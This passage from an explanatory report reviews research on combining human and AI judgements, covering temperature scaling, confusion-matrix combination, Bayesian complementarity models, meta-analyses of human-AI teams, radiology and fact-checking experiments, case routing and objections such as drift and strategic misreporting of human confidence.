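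Training also assumes that the model stays the same. Suppose a company replaces the overconfident AI with a well-calibrated one and doesn't tell its staff. An employee who has learned to read 60% as 32% will now reject answers that are more likely right than wrong. She would have to unlearn her correction, and if the company updates its model every few months, she might never have time to.

Practice on old cases could solve part of the problem. A hospital could take scans with known outcomes, run the current model on them, and let radiologists compare their own confidence and the model's with those outcomes. The hospital would have to include cases that nobody found suspicious at first, exclude any that the model was trained on, and repeat the exercise after each major update. Ma and colleagues suggest studying this kind of "dual calibration", but none of these experiments trained people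 to correct both their own confidence and a model's. The hospital could also use the same cases to recalibrate the model directly, so that radiologists would not each have to learn the correction themselves.

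## When is it better for software to combine the two judgements?

People tend to give a model's advice too little weight, even when they know the model is more accurate than they are. A program can avoid this mistake by correcting both the person's answer and the model's, using past cases with known answers, and then working out which is more likely to be right. Such combinations have often been more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but they gain little when the model is much more accurate than the person.

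### A table of past mistakes

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, built a simple program of this kind for sorting images. The person gives only an answer, because people find it slow and difficult to give calibrated confidence.

The program first corrects the model's probabilities by temperature scaling. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. On a yes-or-no question, for example, T = 2 turns 90% into 75%.

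The program then needs a table of the person's past answers, called a confusion matrix. The entry φ_ij is how often she said i when the true answer was j. If she now says i, and the model's corrected probability for each answer j is m_j, then

probability of j = φ_ij m_j / Σ_k φ_ik m_k

Suppose a photo shows either a bear or a dog. The person says "dog", and the model gives a corrected probability of 95% for a bear. In the past, she has said "dog" for 90% of dogs and 4% of bears. The weight for a dog is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the weight for a bear is 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038, so the program picks the dog, with a probability of 54%. If she had mistaken 10% of bears for dogs, it would pick the bear, with a probability of 68%.

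This is the log-odds rule with the person's track record in place of her stated confidence. It assumes that, for a given true answer, her mistakes are unrelated to the model's output. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that a standard table of errors can describe her only under this assumption.

On two sets of images, the combination made far fewer errors than either party.

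| Images | Person's errors | Model's errors | Combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos, 10 categories | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Distorted photos, 16 categories | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

Ten images with known answers were enough to train a useful combination, even though the program's table has 100 entries. The program starts by assuming that the person is about as accurate as the model, and ten images barely change that assumption. The combination might do worse where the assumption is badly wrong. The human answers came from many online workers, one picked at random for each image, so the table described an average worker rather than any one person.

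Kerrigan and colleagues also changed a model's confidence without changing its answers. When they made it very overconfident, the combination made about as many errors as the model alone, because the person's answer had little effect. When they made it very underconfident, the combination's error rate approached the person's. The combination made fewer errors with the calibrated model than with either of these versions.

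### Adding the person's confidence

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) extended the method to include human confidence and correlated errors. They had 145 people sort distorted images into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers sorted the same images.

The statistical model assumes that the person and the classifier each have a hidden score for every category, and that the right category tends to score higher. Their scores can be correlated. The person usually names the category with her highest score, and that score also determines her confidence rating. The program uses these assumptions to infer the most likely category from her answer, her rating and the classifier's probabilities.

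The table shows how accurate the combination was, depending on what information the program had. "Error record" means a correction for each party's typical mistakes in each category.

| Information the program used | Least distorted images | Most distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Both confidences and the error record | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| Everything except human confidence | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| Everything except the error record | 92.7% | 72.2% |
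| Everything except model confidence | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Human confidence only | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| None of these, only the two answers | 89.5% | 63.6% |

On the most distorted images, human confidence added 5 points when the program had no other information, but only 1 point when it had all the other information. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* later adapted this model as one of its methods for combining human ratings with machine scores.

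Steyvers and colleagues also worked out how different in accuracy a person and a model can be before the pair stops being worthwhile. Their test was whether the mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of models, which is a different standard from beating the better party alone. Let h and m be the strength of the person's and the model's evidence (how far the right category's score stands above the others, relative to the noise), and let ρ be the correlation between their scores. If the noise is equal, then

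strength of the pair = √((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²))

In their data, the correlation was about 0.33 between a person and a model, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two models. With these correlations, if a person is right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the formula implies that a person and a model do better together than two people or two models only if the model is right about 70% to 83% of the time. If the person's and model's scores were uncorrelated, the range would be 63% to 95%. So a model that is somewhat less accurate than a person can still be a better second opinion than another person.

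### When people do the combining

In most research, people have combined the two judgements themselves, with disappointing results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

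| Type of experiment | Combination compared with the better party alone |
|---|---|
| Person more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI more accurate than the person | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |

Two tasks from one study illustrate the first two rows. On bird photos, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern may be that people usually stay close to their own answers, which does little harm when they are more accurate than the AI but a lot when they are less accurate.

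These losses are poor evidence against automatic combination, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small gain (0.22) that could easily be due to chance.

Generative AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that included the AI working alone). Experiments with some division of labour had better results, but they may have differed in other ways too. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong.

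### Radiologists with a model's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how people lose the benefit. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. A panel of five experienced radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses.

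The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve it. The radiologists did move towards the AI's probabilities. This made them more accurate when they had been unsure, but less accurate when they had been confident that a condition was absent or when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

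Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained this. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its probability as independent of their own reading, although both were based largely on the same image.

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the AI, which has detected the same shadow and nothing else, also gives 40%. The right figure is still 40%. If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she will reach 64%. Even if she gives it only half the weight that independent evidence deserves, she will reach 52% and may treat a patient who probably doesn't need treatment. Underweighting alone could not cause this error, because it would only leave her below the right figure.

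Software can avoid both errors by fitting the weights to past cases. A regression that combined the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Recalibrating the radiologists' probabilities did not remove the pattern of help and harm, so correcting their confidence would not have been enough. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows in theory that access to an AI can never hurt someone who combines the evidence perfectly, although it helps less when the person and the AI have overlapping information.

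### Dividing the cases instead

A program can also assign each case to either the person or the model alone. In the radiology experiment, the best policy sent most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's output.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested such a policy on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They measured V(x), how often people correctly judged a statement after seeing that the AI gave it a probability x of being true. The AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so the program should decide the case itself whenever this probability exceeds V(x). For example, if the AI gives 95% and people who see this are right 88% of the time, asking them lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points. If it gives 60% and they are right 72% of the time, asking them raises accuracy by 12 points.

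People did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was unsure. The best policy therefore let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest. A second round of the experiment tested five policies, and each one's accuracy was within 1.6 points of the prediction. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received made almost no difference. The best policy did about as well as a statistical combination that used people's own probabilities, so asking for their confidence would have added little.

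People underused AI for different reasons in the two experiments. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, whereas the fact-checkers responded to it about as much as they should have but were too sure of their own information. Training people to trust a model more would not fix this overconfidence.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the AI also rated factual accuracy, and people took over when its confidence was 62% or lower. In those 280 cases, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. Together, these figures imply that people rated only about 15% of the cases.

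Division works only if the model's confidence is sensitive enough. On some datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The paper suggests better calibration as a remedy, but recalibration does not make the model's confidence more sensitive.

### Diagnoses from doctors and language models

Merging is harder when the answer can be any of thousands of diseases. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians with lists from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The lists covered 2,133 written cases. A program first matched different names for the same disease. It then scored each diagnosis as 1 divided by its place on the list, multiplied by a weight based on the source's past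 accuracy.

Suppose the model has a weight of 1.2 and the doctor 1.0. The model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while the doctor lists only the clot. Pneumonia scores 1.2, and the clot scores 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, so the clot comes first.

Adding one physician improved every model, even though most of the models were better than the average physician. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. Physicians and models seldom made the same wrong diagnosis, so combining their answers rarely gave a wrong one more weight. The models agreed with each other more than with the physicians, especially when they were wrong, which limits how much a second model can replace a physician.

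Zöller and colleagues caution that the gains are probably an upper limit, because the platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value. The models are also old now, and a stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians and a custom GPT system assessed cases separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who used the AI scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. The difference between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it was not significant, but the trial gives no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's score.

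### When the model is far more accurate

The formula from Steyvers and colleagues also shows that a much weaker judge can add little to the combined judgement. The table gives the formula's results for yes-or-no questions and a person who is right 75% of the time.

| Model alone | Combined, scores correlated at 0.33 | Combined, scores uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 79.6% | 83.0% |
| 85% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
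| 95% | 95.1% | 96.2% |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the program has each party's full evidence, not just an answer and a confidence rating. With a 95% accurate model and the correlation found in the image experiment, the person adds about one correct answer in a thousand.

Her confidence can still matter in the few cases where the model is unsure. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when she feels certain. When they disagree, the program should follow her if the model's calibrated confidence is 60%, but not if it is 95%. She will also add more if she has information the model lacks, as the radiologists did with clinical histories.

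Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o in their fact-checking policy with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate assumes that people would do as well on statements where the new model has low confidence as on those where GPT-4o did. Statements that are hard for the new model may also be harder for people, in which case people would add even less. Specialists with private information might add more than the study's online participants did.

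### Objections to automatic combination

Past cases may not resemble new ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was reliable, or started checking it less carefully. Either way, a program that still used the first year's record would overestimate how independent their agreement with the AI was by then.

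Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky note that regular recalibration can deal with slow changes. When a hospital switches to a new model, it can reuse any answers its doctors recorded before seeing the old model's answers. Sudden changes are harder to handle. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, examining when combining the two judgements would help under every plausible estimate of how they relate to the truth, rather than under a single estimate.

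People may also misstate their confidence to get their way. Priya, the fraud checker who is right on 90% of the claims she knows best and 50% of the rest, might learn that the program uses her answer only when her confidence is above 85%. She could then report 90% every time. Recalibration would lower that figure to 70%, her actual accuracy across all claims, but her reports would no longer distinguish the claims she knows best from the rest. The pair's accuracy would fall from 82.5% to the model's 75%.

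Paying her by a proper scoring rule would reward honesty if she cares more about the payment than about winning the argument. The program could also ignore her stated confidence and use her past errors on each type of claim, as Kerrigan and colleagues did. In the image experiment, leaving out human confidence lowered accuracy by a point or less when the program had the other information.

The remaining objection is that some decisions require a responsible human. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2023) say that combining the judgements statistically is not viable when a person has to make the final decision. Kerrigan and colleagues also worry that people may lose autonomy and stop making an effort if they can't see how a program uses their answers.

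Zöller and colleagues suggest giving the combined result to the responsible doctor as a recommendation. This keeps a person in charge, but the doctor may count her own judgement twice. Suppose Tom is 60% likely to be right about a claim, the model is 75% likely to be right, and they agree. If their errors are independent, the combined figure is 82%. If Tom then adds his own judgement again, he will reach 87%. The display would have to show that the figure already includes his judgement.

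Another option is a hybrid confirmation tree, which brings in a second expert only when the first expert and the AI disagree. If the second expert then decides, a person has endorsed every final answer. If the radiologist is right on 80 scans in 100, the model is right on 85, and their errors are independent, they agree on the right answer for 68 scans and disagree on 29. A second radiologist who is right on 80% of those disagreements would bring the number of correct answers to about 91. If the disputed scans are harder and she is right on only 60% of them, the number is about 85, no better than the model alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) likewise found that success seems to depend on people and AI making uncorrelated decisions.
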